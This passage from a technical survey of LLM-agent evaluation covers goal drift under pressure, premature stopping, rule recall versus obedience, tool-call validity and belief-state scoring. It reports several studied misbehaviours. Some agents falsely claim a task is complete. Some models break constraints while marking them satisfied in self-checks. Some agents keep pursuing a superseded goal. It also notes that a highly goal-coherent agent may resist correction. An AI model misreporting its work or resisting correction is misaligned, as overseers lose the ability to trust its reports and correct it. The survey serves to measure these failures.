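All three amounts are measured at time *t*. If the agent has 8 million dollars in stocks that serve its goal and 2 million in stocks that don't, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (8 − 2)/10 = 0.2. When the agent has invested everything, the score equals the share of its money in stocks that don't serve the goal. Cash counts half as much as money in those stocks, so 8 million in the right stocks and 2 million in cash gives 0.1. The formula uses no baseline run and assumes that a coherent agent would put all its money into the right stocks, as the system prompt requires.

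The two formulas treat recovery differently. Suppose an agent receives 1 million dollars a quarter for ten quarters, and prices don't change. It buys the wrong stocks for two quarters, then sells them and buys only the right ones. Under the newer formula, its score is 1 after the second quarter and 0 from the third quarter onward.

The older formula covers the whole period. The agent had $12 million to invest, $10 million in new money and $2 million from the sale, and put $10 million of that total into the right stocks. Against a perfect baseline, its final score is 1 − 10/12, or about 0.17. Further good quarters would bring the score closer to zero, but never to zero itself.

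The newer score is better for checking whether an agent is currently pursuing its goal, and the older one is better for checking whether it ever abandoned it. Plotting the newer score at every step shows both. Evaluators can also plot a survival curve, which shows the share of runs that have not yet abandoned the goal after each step.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning. They ran each stock-trading experiment with 10 seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choice of stocks and messages. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed no goal drift beyond minor fluctuations.

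The researchers then gave each model the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually named the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Every model started from the same history, so a different one might have changed the ranking.

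In a related experiment with a temporary goal, the researchers saw that an agent can name the right goal without carrying it out, so an evaluator who only asks for the goal can miss the failure. Many models put their new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks that they or GPT-4o-mini had bought earlier. In one run, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and identified two holdings as candidates for sale, but kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

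To see whether the results carried over, Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent orders the queue in an emergency room. Its assigned goal is to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths push it to treat the sickest first. An inversion is a pair of patients in the wrong order according to the assigned goal, and the score is

GD_*t* = inversions in the queue / possible inversions in the queue.

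With two insured and two uninsured patients, four inversions are possible. If the order is uninsured, insured, insured, uninsured, there are two inversions and the score is 0.5.

With five seeds per experiment, most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recovered much better when sorting a queue than when managing a portfolio. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after inheriting a history of yielding to pressure. The researchers suspect that queue sorting is less ambiguous, but they also mention differences in run length and the models' own values as possible reasons. A model's resistance to inherited drift in one environment is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

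### Drift or a reasonable reading?

An agent that departs from the evaluator's goal may simply have understood the prompt differently. If a fund told its manager to maximize profits and its stakeholders then wrote that they were worried about pollution, a human manager might conclude that the fund's priorities had changed. This kind of inference could partly explain the high drift scores Arike and colleagues found with the simple prompt, since drift fell when the prompt ruled it out.

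Menon and colleagues tested the objection by comparing two prompts. The stronger prompt used by Arike and colleagues told the agent to spend 100% of its quarterly budget on the goal, which could be read as covering only the new money. The prompt from Menon and colleagues' own experiments explicitly included earlier investments. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly with the explicit prompt but not with the older one. The other models drifted about as much or slightly less with the explicit prompt, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drifted slightly more.

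Ambiguity therefore explains GPT-5-mini's apparent drift well, but not most of the drift in the other models. Qwen3-235B's refusal to sell is also hard to attribute to ambiguity, because its prompt said that earlier investments counted. Menon and colleagues note that when a clearer prompt helps, the agent may have been unsure what the original prompt meant, or may have favored the reading that suited its existing preferences.

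Another disagreement is about whose instructions count. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Following the user is a goal error only if the user lacked the authority to change the goal. How often a model followed the system prompt in this test also predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B followed it more often than the Gemini models, yet was more susceptible to drift in several other experiments.

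### Stopping before the work is done

An agent can serve the right goal at every step and still stop too soon. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, measured this in May 2026 with PushBench, a set of tasks that ask for a fixed number of items, such as 100 files from a code repository that match a description. A program called a verifier checks each item. The run is complete only if

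number of distinct valid items ≥ *N*,

where *N* is the number requested. If the agent claims to have finished with fewer, the researchers record a false completion. If it ends the run or turns to the user without such a claim, they record premature stopping. They also compare the agent's reported count with the true one. An agent that reports 100 items but has only 80 has an error of |100 − 80|/100 = 0.2.

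Cai and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with gpt-5.4. Both completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of nine that asked for 100. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted items, past searches and the remaining count didn't help them complete more tasks.

Some of these failures were state errors rather than a lack of persistence, because the agent had lost track of its own progress. In a simpler scaffold, gpt-5.4 succeeded on 30.6% of tasks across all target sizes. Its success rate rose to 47.2% when the scaffold prevented it from stopping early, and to 69.4% when the scaffold also tracked which items it had submitted and which search pages it had seen. The last version of the scaffold also corrected some actions, so better tracking may not account for the whole gain.

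*BABA-Bench* (2026) has agents handle cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still to do, and 219 reached the action limit. When Gemini 3.7 Flash received a verified route through the case, its success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, so most of its early stops probably happened because it couldn't find the next step rather than because it had abandoned the goal.

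Pushing an agent to continue can also lead it to break a rule if that is the only way to finish. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) counts rule violations with and without pressure to finish, so that evaluators can measure persistence and obedience separately. In the runs with pressure, the scaffold instructs the agent to finish the task and sends it back to work up to six times. The scaffold labels each of these messages as not coming from the user, because the agent might otherwise reasonably take a second request as permission to break the rule.

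### When the user changes the request

So far, the right goal has mostly been the one the agent received at the start. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, studied the opposite problem in September 2026, in which an agent fails because it keeps following an old request. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks that have automatic graders into conversations. A simulated user adds, deletes and replaces requests, and the software keeps an exact record of those in force. If *G*_*t* is the current set and the user replaces request *g* with *g*′, the next set is

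*G*_*t*+1 = (*G*_*t* ∖ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}.

In the flight example, *g* would be "Saturday" and *g*′ would be "Sunday". The grader judges the agent's answer against the final set.

Across 627 tasks, the mean score of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more replaced and withdrawn requests. The conversations also grew from 13 turns on average to 37, which could have caused the drop, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control on a smaller set of tasks. The user gave the final request in the first turn and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The mean score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message. It was 0.469 in conversations with the same number of turns but real revisions.

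Eight recent models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of 125 tasks when it received the final request in one message, but only 18.4% in the hardest conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 22.4%. The smallest drop among the eight was 34 percentage points.

But agents can score lower for reasons other than obeying an outdated request. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often dropped deleted requests correctly and still failed. In function-calling tasks, for example, a common error was putting a new value in the wrong field, which resembles binding drift. The researchers also gave Qwen3.5-122B an exact list of the current requests just before it answered. Its mean score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single message, so the old conversation apparently still interfered.

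Evaluators can accidentally hide this failure by having the simulated user restate the full request before the agent acts. In a version with live tools, the revisions lowered a partial-credit score by 0.103, but the gap disappeared when the simulated user repeated the complete final request at the end.

Menon and colleagues tested a more drastic change. After the agents had spent 15 steps maximizing profits, they rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too when it used extended reasoning. In one such run, it identified its earlier actions as the opposite of its mandate and chose to sell its polluting stocks.

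### Recalling a rule and obeying it

An agent can break a constraint because the constraint is no longer in its context or because the agent doesn't apply it. Long runs can remove constraints through compaction, in which the agent replaces its context with a summary to save space. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, on average, about one of three user rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth.

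The main goal seems to survive compaction better than rules about how to work. In *3D GameDev Arena*, which tests current models, goal retention was between 96% and 100% over full runs, even though the agents' contexts were compacted several times. On the largest tasks, kimi-k3's goal retention dipped in the first quarter of the run, not at the end. When agents went wrong, they left their plan or broke a rule about how to work, but didn't abandon the game. A half-built game may itself remind the agent of its goal, while a rule such as "don't install new packages" can disappear from the summary without a trace.

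To separate forgetting from disobedience, evaluators can copy a conversation at some point and continue the copies differently. They ask one copy to state the rule and give the other the next task. Because the question appears in only one copy, it can't remind the model of the rule in the other. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, used this method in October. Let *r* be 1 if the model states the rule correctly and *b* be 1 if it obeys the rule. One of their measures of the gap between recall and obedience is the share of cases in which the model knows the rule but breaks it:

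SIC⁺ = (number of cases with *r* = 1 and *b* = 0) / (number of all cases).

Evaluators have to compare recall of a rule with obedience to it in each conversation. If a model recalls the rule in nine of ten conversations and obeys it in nine of ten, the averages match, but the model may have recalled and broken the rule in one conversation and obeyed it in another where it couldn't recall it.

Zhu and Yuan tested seven models with rules about numbers, format, persona, facts and logic. In conversations of up to 12 turns, the share of successful answers ranged from 62.4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the other models could also still state the rule in 27 of their 32. The count of 70 may be somewhat too high, because an answer that obeyed the rule but didn't fully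 answer the user's request also counted as a failure.

A model that remembers a rule but breaks it isn't always weakly committed to it. In a follow-up with conversations of up to 50 turns, six models recalled every numerical rule at turn 50 but obeyed only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the answer. A model told to write exactly 80 words may try to comply but miscount. Testing the same rule in a fresh conversation would help distinguish this lack of ability from a goal error.

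In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (April 2026) found a similar gap when models had to improve research proposals. Each of 38 briefs contained firm constraints, such as a budget. Over six turns, a user asked for changes such as more novelty or an additional component. The full brief stayed in the context, and the models could restate it almost perfectly. Yet the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but violated them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

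Those figures depend heavily on the judge, which was Claude Opus 4.6. When GPT-5.4 judged the same runs, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the failures that Claude found, the model had stretched a constraint rather than clearly violated it. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because both judges found lower adherence under pressure, and human raters found clear violations in 7.7% of single-turn runs and 36.6% of runs under pressure. But some of these models may have put the user's latest request ahead of the brief, so the ambiguity objection applies here too.

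Asking the models to check their own work didn't help much. Kruthof found 229 cases in which a model departed from a constraint and also listed it in its final checklist. The models marked the constraint as satisfied in 223 of these cases and never flagged a problem. In Arike and colleagues' test, by contrast, the goals that models stated at the end matched their drift scores fairly well. Models may be better at reporting which goal they are pursuing than at detecting when they have broken one of its constraints.

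Reminders have mixed effects. When Kruthof had the models restate the brief partway through, the share of runs that broke known constraints fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but barely changed for Llama-3.3-70B. Outdated reminders can also do harm. In Zhu and Yuan's test, repeating a rule that the user had already replaced led models to apply the old rule in 74.3% of cases. When the researchers updated the reminder, this fell to zero. A scaffold that repeats the goal before every action therefore needs the same up-to-date record as the evaluator.

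### Keeping to a bad goal

In the emergency room simulation, an agent gets a perfect score by placing every insured patient ahead of every uninsured one, however sick they are. Critical patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step, but moving an uninsured one to the front of the queue worsens the agent's drift score.

Goal coherence therefore measures reliability, not good behavior. Menon and colleagues point out that greater resistance to drift could increase some risks. An agent that deceives or manipulates people is less dangerous if it can't keep to its aim for long, and an agent that never departs from its goal may also resist correction. A developer who wants an agent to refuse harmful instructions has to test for that separately, because a refusal would count as drift in a test like this one.

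## Measuring whether actions are valid

An agent can keep to its goal and still get nothing done if the environment rejects its calls. Evaluators usually measure the percentage of actions that are valid. That percentage depends on how they define "valid", which calls they count, and whether the log contains every call the agent attempted.

### Five tests for a call

An agent usually acts by writing a call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts. The table shows test results for 20 calls from a made-up run of the airline agent. Each test applies only to the calls that passed the previous one.

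| Test | A call that fails it | Calls tested | Calls that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call parses | A closing bracket is missing | 20 | 19 |
| The tool and arguments match the schema | The time is "6:30 PM" instead of "18:30" | 19 | 17 |
| Its preconditions hold in the current state | The flight has sold out | 17 | 16 |
| Policy permits it | The customer has not consented | 16 | 15 |
| It has the intended effect | It books the wrong Saturday flight | 15 | 13 |

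The first four tests together cover action validity. The fifth goes further, because a valid call can still change the wrong thing.

Researchers separate these tests in different ways. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) uses a parser that removes formatting marks and surrounding text before it reads a call, so the paper also reports how many responses parse without this cleanup. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks the tool's name, the argument names and the data types, which corresponds to the second test. *Diagnosing with Insights* puts schema violations and errors reported by the tool in one category, which can therefore include failed preconditions. *ToolGate* (2026) checks preconditions before execution and blocks, for example, calls that use invented file identifiers.

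A call that passes the first three tests can still make the final result wrong. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted the first call of a run and replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fit the schema, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven older models, this raised the share of wrong final results from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where the altered run had no rejected calls, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. Using three language models as judges failed to detect most of the effect, with their judgments showing an overall increase of only 2.5 points.

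### Choosing the denominator

In the made-up run, the environment rejected 4 of the 20 attempted calls, so validity is 16/20, or 80%. If the evaluator also counts the policy violation as invalid, it is 15/20, or 75%. Of the 17 calls that matched the schema, 16 were executable, or 94%. All three figures are correct, so a validity rate means little unless the evaluator states which tests and denominator were used.

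Suppose the scaffold corrects the four rejected calls, sends them again and logs only the corrected versions. The log then contains 20 calls and 20 executions, or 100%. If the scaffold deletes the rejected calls instead, the log contains 16 calls and 16 executions, which is also 100%. Repairing calls may help users, but the figure no longer describes what the model produced. A developer who moved the same model to a scaffold without repairs could find that fewer of its calls execute.

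To calculate validity at each level, an evaluator needs a log of:

- the model's raw output, before any parsing
- the parser's result, including failures
- the call as executed, if the scaffold changed it
- the tool's response or error message
- the relevant state before and after the call
- the rules in force and any consent the user gave
- for each retry, the attempt it replaces and whether the model or the scaffold started it

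Gurram's logs, for example, keep both the arguments the model wrote and the arguments the tool received. If they kept only the second, an evaluator would blame the model for values that Gurram had inserted.

Even with a complete log, the validity rate depends on which calls the agent makes and how often it repeats them. If the airline agent repeats one of its rejected calls ten more times, validity falls from 80% to 16/30, or 53%, although the agent has made no new kind of mistake. If it instead adds 20 successful flight searches, validity rises to 36/40, or 90%, but the agent is no better at booking. An agent that only reads can score close to 100% without doing the job. Reporting reads and writes separately helps with this problem, and counting each distinct rejected call once helps with the repeats.

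*LiveClawBench* (2026) measures what happens after an error:

recovery quality = (retries with changed arguments + switches to another tool) / calls after an error.

Suppose the airline agent changes its approach after each of its four rejections. Its recovery quality is then 4/4, or 100%. With the ten repeats, it falls to 4/14, or 29%. We can tell from this drop that the agent got stuck, which we couldn't tell from the fall in validity alone.

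A missing call doesn't affect the rate. ToolScan, one of the error schemes that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed, lists "insufficient API calls" as a separate type of error.

### Calls that never reach the log

Sometimes the evaluator misses a call that the model made. The model writes calls in a format set by a template, and a parser turns the text into actions. If the template and parser use different formats, the parser finds no call and may report no error. The log then looks the same as if the model had made no call.

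Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how the template and parser affect a model's score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used tool-call benchmark (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.00 on simple Python calls with a setup based on general guidance for its model family, and 0.96 with a template and parser made for that model. Changing only the template or only the parser recovered none of 200 first calls, while changing both recovered 196.

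The repair had a smaller effect on task success. On 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the model had attempted calls beforehand, but none were executed. The repair raised the number of executed calls to 636, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

A scaffold can also discard a call that it could have executed. In Gurram's scaffold, if a model writes a call and a final answer in the same reply, the parser accepts the answer and never runs the call. This was a major reason agents reported tool results without executing any tool, which happened in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

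### What constrained output guarantees

Developers can prevent many malformed calls with constrained output. A language model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. At each step, software removes the tokens that would break the required format, and the next token comes from those that remain. If the output finishes before it reaches the length limit, it will parse and match the parts of the schema that the software enforces.

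Constraining a model's output can improve results considerably. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 programming problems and a tool for testing its code. In 22 cases, instead of calling the testing tool, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write. Constrained output eliminated this error, raising the number of problems with a valid, executed call from 73 to 97 and the number solved from 44 to 61. At least 36 problems still remained unsolved despite a valid call.

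In the flight example, a schema could reject "6:30 PM", but it would accept "12:40" as well as "18:30". The schema doesn't show whether a seat is left or whether the customer has consented. A required field can even make a bad call more likely, because the agent has to put something in it. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing information instead of asking the user.

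Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested how much of the difficulty comes from the form of the call. They rewrote a set of tools without changing what an agent could do with them. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77% of tasks with the original tools, but on 36% when all the functions in a domain were merged into one tool. Forcing the first call to match the schema recovered 29 of the 41 lost points. In another version, each action required the agent to open a transaction, enter the arguments one at a time and commit. Success was 28% with this version, and forcing the first call to match the schema lowered it by 11 points.

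They also reran the tasks while accepting calls that broke the schema but had a clear meaning. Older Qwen models improved most with the merged tool, because they had kept using the original tool names. The Qwen3.5 models made almost none of these errors. Evaluators can use this comparison to distinguish a good decision in the wrong form from a bad decision.

If the software constrains output so that schema errors are impossible, a 100% pass rate on the second test is due to the software. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same constraints for both.

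### Step accuracy

A valid action can still be a poor one. If the airline agent searches for hotels after the customer has approved a flight, the search may pass the first four tests, but it doesn't bring the booking any closer. Step accuracy measures this kind of quality:

step accuracy = steps with an optimal action / all steps.

Rakhsha and colleagues use this measure in LUMINA and count an action as optimal if it is part of at least one best way to continue from the current state. In their grid game, stepping into a hole is usually a valid action that lowers step accuracy. In their list game, removing an item out of order is invalid.

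An evaluator needs the rules of the environment to check whether an action is valid. Checking step accuracy also requires knowing the best next action, which is rarely possible outside games and other small, fully specified tasks. Step accuracy can also overstate how well an agent did after a mistake, because evaluators score each action from the agent's current state. For example, an agent that makes one wrong turn and then takes nine optimal steps back scores 90%.

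### How function-calling benchmarks score calls

Early agent benchmarks counted rejected actions directly. AgentBench (2023) distinguished replies in the wrong format from well-formed actions that the environment didn't allow. AgentBoard (2024) reported "grounding accuracy", the percentage of actions that the environment could execute. Both measures roughly cover the first three tests.

BFCL, now in its fourth version, checks a single call by comparing its structure with a reference (*Small agents should know what their tools do*, 2026). This is stricter than a validity check, because a call that executes but has the wrong arguments still fails the test. For conversations with several turns, BFCL executes the calls and checks after each turn whether the state matches the reference and whether the required results have appeared. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score almost perfectly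 on some single-call tests and still fail the longer conversations.

*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined what the second method misses. BFCL silently drops steps that it can't decode, and extra calls don't lower the score if the state and results are correct. An agent can therefore make many invalid calls and still get full marks. *CAREFUL-Bench* replayed the calls one by one and withdrew credit from conversations that contained an unrequested destructive call, such as an extra deletion or payment, or a repeated write that changed the state again.

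| 200 basic conversations | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Llama-xLAM-2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL score | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| Score after the extra checks | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| Failed calls | 86 | 166 |
| Unrequested destructive calls | 17 | 48 |
| Reads beyond the reference | 459 | 67 |

The small open model leads on the official score, but Sonnet leads after the extra checks. Sonnet also makes far more reads than the reference solution, which would raise its validity rate even if both models made the same number of bad writes.

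BFCL has no equivalent of the fourth test. Its scripted user never answers questions, so an agent that asks for permission before deleting a file fails the turn. Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who answers, and Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. Haiku mostly asked for clarification rather than permission. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive action, it completed only six with every such action confirmed, and no other model completed more. But the users had requested these actions, so proceeding without confirmation wasn't necessarily a violation.

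*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests agents on real servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In results from February 2026, the top three models passed 78.2% to 82.2% of tasks. Failed tool calls were the main problem for some weaker models, but nearly two thirds of all diagnosed failures were "cognitive".

Small score differences on such leaderboards may come from the graders. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit of four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL, in which the graders' verdicts differed from people's 18.5% of the time.

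### Checking the result instead of the call

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built Thinkingbox, a test environment that grades the result of an agent's work. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal company support. The agent talks to a simulated user and works with a company's databases under a written policy. Afterwards, a program compares the final databases with the correct ones. It looks for wrong values, missing changes and unwanted extra changes, such as a duplicate refund. Thirty tasks also require the final message to meet certain conditions. A run passes only if every check passes:

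*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ,

where each check *c* is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

The agent can take any route to the correct result, and a rejected call doesn't count against it if it recovers. But in the 477 tasks without conditions on the message, the agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the user and still pass.

Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times per model. The last column below is each model's average number of tool errors per run divided by its average number of calls.

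| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tool errors per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 18 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 148 | 0 | 17 |

Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it solved only 68 of them every time. GPT-6 Astra passed about as many runs overall and solved 231 tasks every time.

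The error rates are almost the same for all five models, even though Claude Opus 5 passed more than ten times as many runs as Qwen3.5-9B. The share of calls that return an error is therefore a poor predictor of which agent will complete its task. Some of these errors may be harmless, such as a search that finds nothing.

Failed runs often look normal, too. Of 79,853 failed runs, 80.9% ended cleanly after at least one call that could change the databases. In 67.2%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

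### A bad call or a false belief?

Li and colleagues gave each failed run one "dominant signature". The average shares across 14 models were:

| Signature | Share of failures | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | The agent did not recover from a tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | A change went through, but the final state was wrong |
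| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | The agent left the user's request unresolved or gave a contradictory reply |
| No state-changing action | 2.9% | The agent never made a required change |

The "tool usage" label, which covers four fifths of failures, includes well-formed calls that failed because of the state of the database as well as badly written ones. The program also checks for this kind of failure first and gives each run only one label, so a run with both a lookup failure it never recovered from and a wrong refund counts only as "tool usage". In the separate analysis of 79,853 failed runs, 77.6% ended with a wrong value in the database. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.3%, because a missing change can also leave a wrong value, but it suggests that many wrong results go uncounted when each run gets a single label.

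The labels also can't distinguish a bad call from a false belief that led to it. In one run labeled "tool usage", a recently promoted employee asked for write access to an internal admin panel. The agent saw that the employee had read-only access and called the tool that grants access. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access. The agent may have wrongly believed that the tool could upgrade existing access, or it may have known otherwise and called the tool anyway. The call and the error message would be the same in both cases.

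Li and colleagues describe the signatures as observable diagnostics, not as unique causes. To look for the cause, an evaluator could rerun the task, as in the flight example, and tell the agent that the tool can't change existing access. If the agent then usually turned to another solution, a false belief would be the more likely explanation.

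## Scoring what the agent says about the current state

To find out what the agent in the admin panel run believed, an evaluator could also pause the run, ask the agent to describe the current state, and compare its answer with the true state.

### Taking a snapshot

The procedure has four steps:

1. After an observation arrives and before the agent acts again, save a copy of the environment's true state. This copy is the snapshot.
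2. Write the parts that matter for the task as facts that a person or program can check, such as "the 12:40 flight costs 220 dollars extra".
3. Ask the question in a copy of the conversation, as in the tests of whether models recall a rule.
4. Match each of the agent's statements to a fact.

The evaluator should choose the facts before seeing the answer. Adding easy ones, such as the customer's name, would raise the score even if the agent knew nothing about the flights. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. "Does the 12:40 still cost 180 dollars?" hints that the price may have changed. "What do you know about the Saturday flights?" avoids that hint, but the agent may leave out things it knows.

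A snapshot test compares the database with what the agent believes it contains, whereas the grader in τ-bench tests the outcome by checking the database's final state. In the original flight example, the customer got a Saturday seat while the agent still believed the change had cost 180 dollars. An agent that runs out of steps just before booking could also know the state perfectly and still fail the task.

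### A worked example

In this variant of the flight example, the agent misreads the error message at step 4 and thinks the change went through. The evaluator takes a snapshot at that point and lists ten relevant facts, seven of which the agent could have known from its observations so far. The agent makes eight statements. Six of them are true, and all six were knowable.

| Fact | True state | Agent's statement | Knowable so far? | Verdict |
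|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six facts, such as the customer's consent and the price of the 18:30 | As observed | Correct | Yes | True beliefs |
| Whether the booking has changed | It has not | It has | Yes, from the error message | False belief |
| Extra cost of the 12:40 | 220 dollars | 180 dollars | No, the fare rose after the search | Stale belief |
| Seats left on the 12:40 | Three | No statement | No | Ignorance |
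| Whether the customer's saved card is valid | It is | No statement | No | Ignorance |

Three measures summarize the result:

- precision = true statements / all statements = 6/8 = 75%
- recall = facts stated correctly / all relevant facts = 6/10 = 60%
- recall of knowable facts = knowable facts stated correctly / all knowable facts = 6/7 = 86%

An agent could score well on precision alone by stating one safe fact and nothing else. If recall were the only measure, the agent would lose points for not knowing about the card, which no tool result had mentioned. The gap between 60% and 86% shows that most of what the agent missed was information it had not yet received.

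The stale price lowers precision, even though the agent read the search result correctly. If the evaluator scored the statements against the agent's observations instead of the true state, precision would be 7/8, or 88%. Reporting both figures separates errors the agent made by misreading the evidence from errors that arose because the state changed after the agent observed it.

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that databases, ledgers and inboxes often change between an agent's visits without notifying it, so the agent can find out whether an old belief is still true only by checking again.

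### Beliefs that survive contrary evidence

A stale belief is a more serious error once the agent has seen evidence against it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for such errors in *Theory of Space*, using agents that explored three connected rooms with 12 objects. At each step, the researchers asked the agent for a map of what it had seen and compared the map with the true layout. After the first exploration, they secretly moved or turned four objects and let the agent explore again.

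Agents given text descriptions found nearly all the changes. With images, GPT-5.2 still gave the old direction for 68.9% of the objects that had been turned, compared with 5.5% with text. Some of these errors may have come from misreading the images rather than failing to update, since the model also had trouble recognizing which way objects faced when it first saw them.

Asking at every step also showed that agents replaced correct beliefs with wrong ones later in the run. Asking only at the end would not have shown this, because the final map looks the same whether the agent never located an object or located it and then lost track of it.

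Zhang and colleagues tested ignorance separately. They gave the agent an empty floor plan with marked points and asked which points it had not yet observed. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In text, GPT-5.2 scored 64.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 79.2%. An agent that wrongly thinks it has seen everything will stop too early instead of going to look at the areas it missed.

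### A single accuracy figure

Some studies use one number for the whole state. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, gave an agent a fixed set of fields, such as an object's location or whether a tool is available, and calculated

state accuracy = fields where the agent's value is correct / all fields.

The flight agent would score 6/10. This score is easy to track over time, but a missing value lowers it as much as a false one.

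Their agents, all based on the older GPT-4o mini, could use a step to check the true value of one field. In an environment where tools depend on each other, the method for choosing what to check used four signals, including the agent's stated uncertainty. Dropping that signal raised state accuracy at the end of the run from 43.1% to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Each check uses a step that the agent could have used for the task, so higher state accuracy doesn't guarantee higher task success.

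Song and Cai also compared when the agent's beliefs and actions went wrong. In two worlds where objects and routes changed, state accuracy fell below 60% before the agent's actions broke down in 49% of runs, and afterwards in 1.3%. In the world of tools, the two orders were about equally common, because one false belief about a required tool can make an action fail while state accuracy, which averages over all the agent's beliefs, is still high.

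### Scoring probabilities

An agent that is 55% sure of a false price has made a smaller mistake than one that is 99% sure. If the agent attaches a probability *p* to each statement, the evaluator can calculate the Brier score, the average squared distance from the truth:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Here, *N* is the number of statements, and *y* is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the agent is 90% sure that the 12:40 costs 180 dollars, and that is false, the statement adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the sum. At 60%, it would add 0.36. A useful baseline is 0.25, the score of an agent that always says 50%, whether its statements are true or false.

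When the possible states exclude each other, the evaluator can instead score the agent by the probability it gives to the true one. If the true price is 220 dollars, an agent that puts 70% on 180 dollars, 20% on 220 and 10% on anything else scores 0.2. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines belief quality this way.

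Training an agent on this second score rewards it for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a statement is true 70% of the time. An agent that honestly says 70% gets an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that says 100% gets 0.70. Under the Brier score, the honest answer does better, with an average penalty of 0.21 compared with 0.30.

Zou and colleagues used belief scores to measure separately how well an agent gathers evidence and how well it updates its beliefs in response. An agent may ask a patient useless questions, or ask good ones and ignore the answers. The researchers measured evidence gathering by how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the answers to the agent's questions, and updating by how much the agent's own beliefs improved.

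In a medical question-answering task, training on final results raised the reward of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but its beliefs improved little and its questions didn't get better. Replacing every answer from the patient with "Unknown" lowered the untrained agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 and the trained agent's from 61.00 to 55.50. The smaller drop shows that the trained agent depended less on what the patient told it.

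### Beliefs in words: Agent-BRACE

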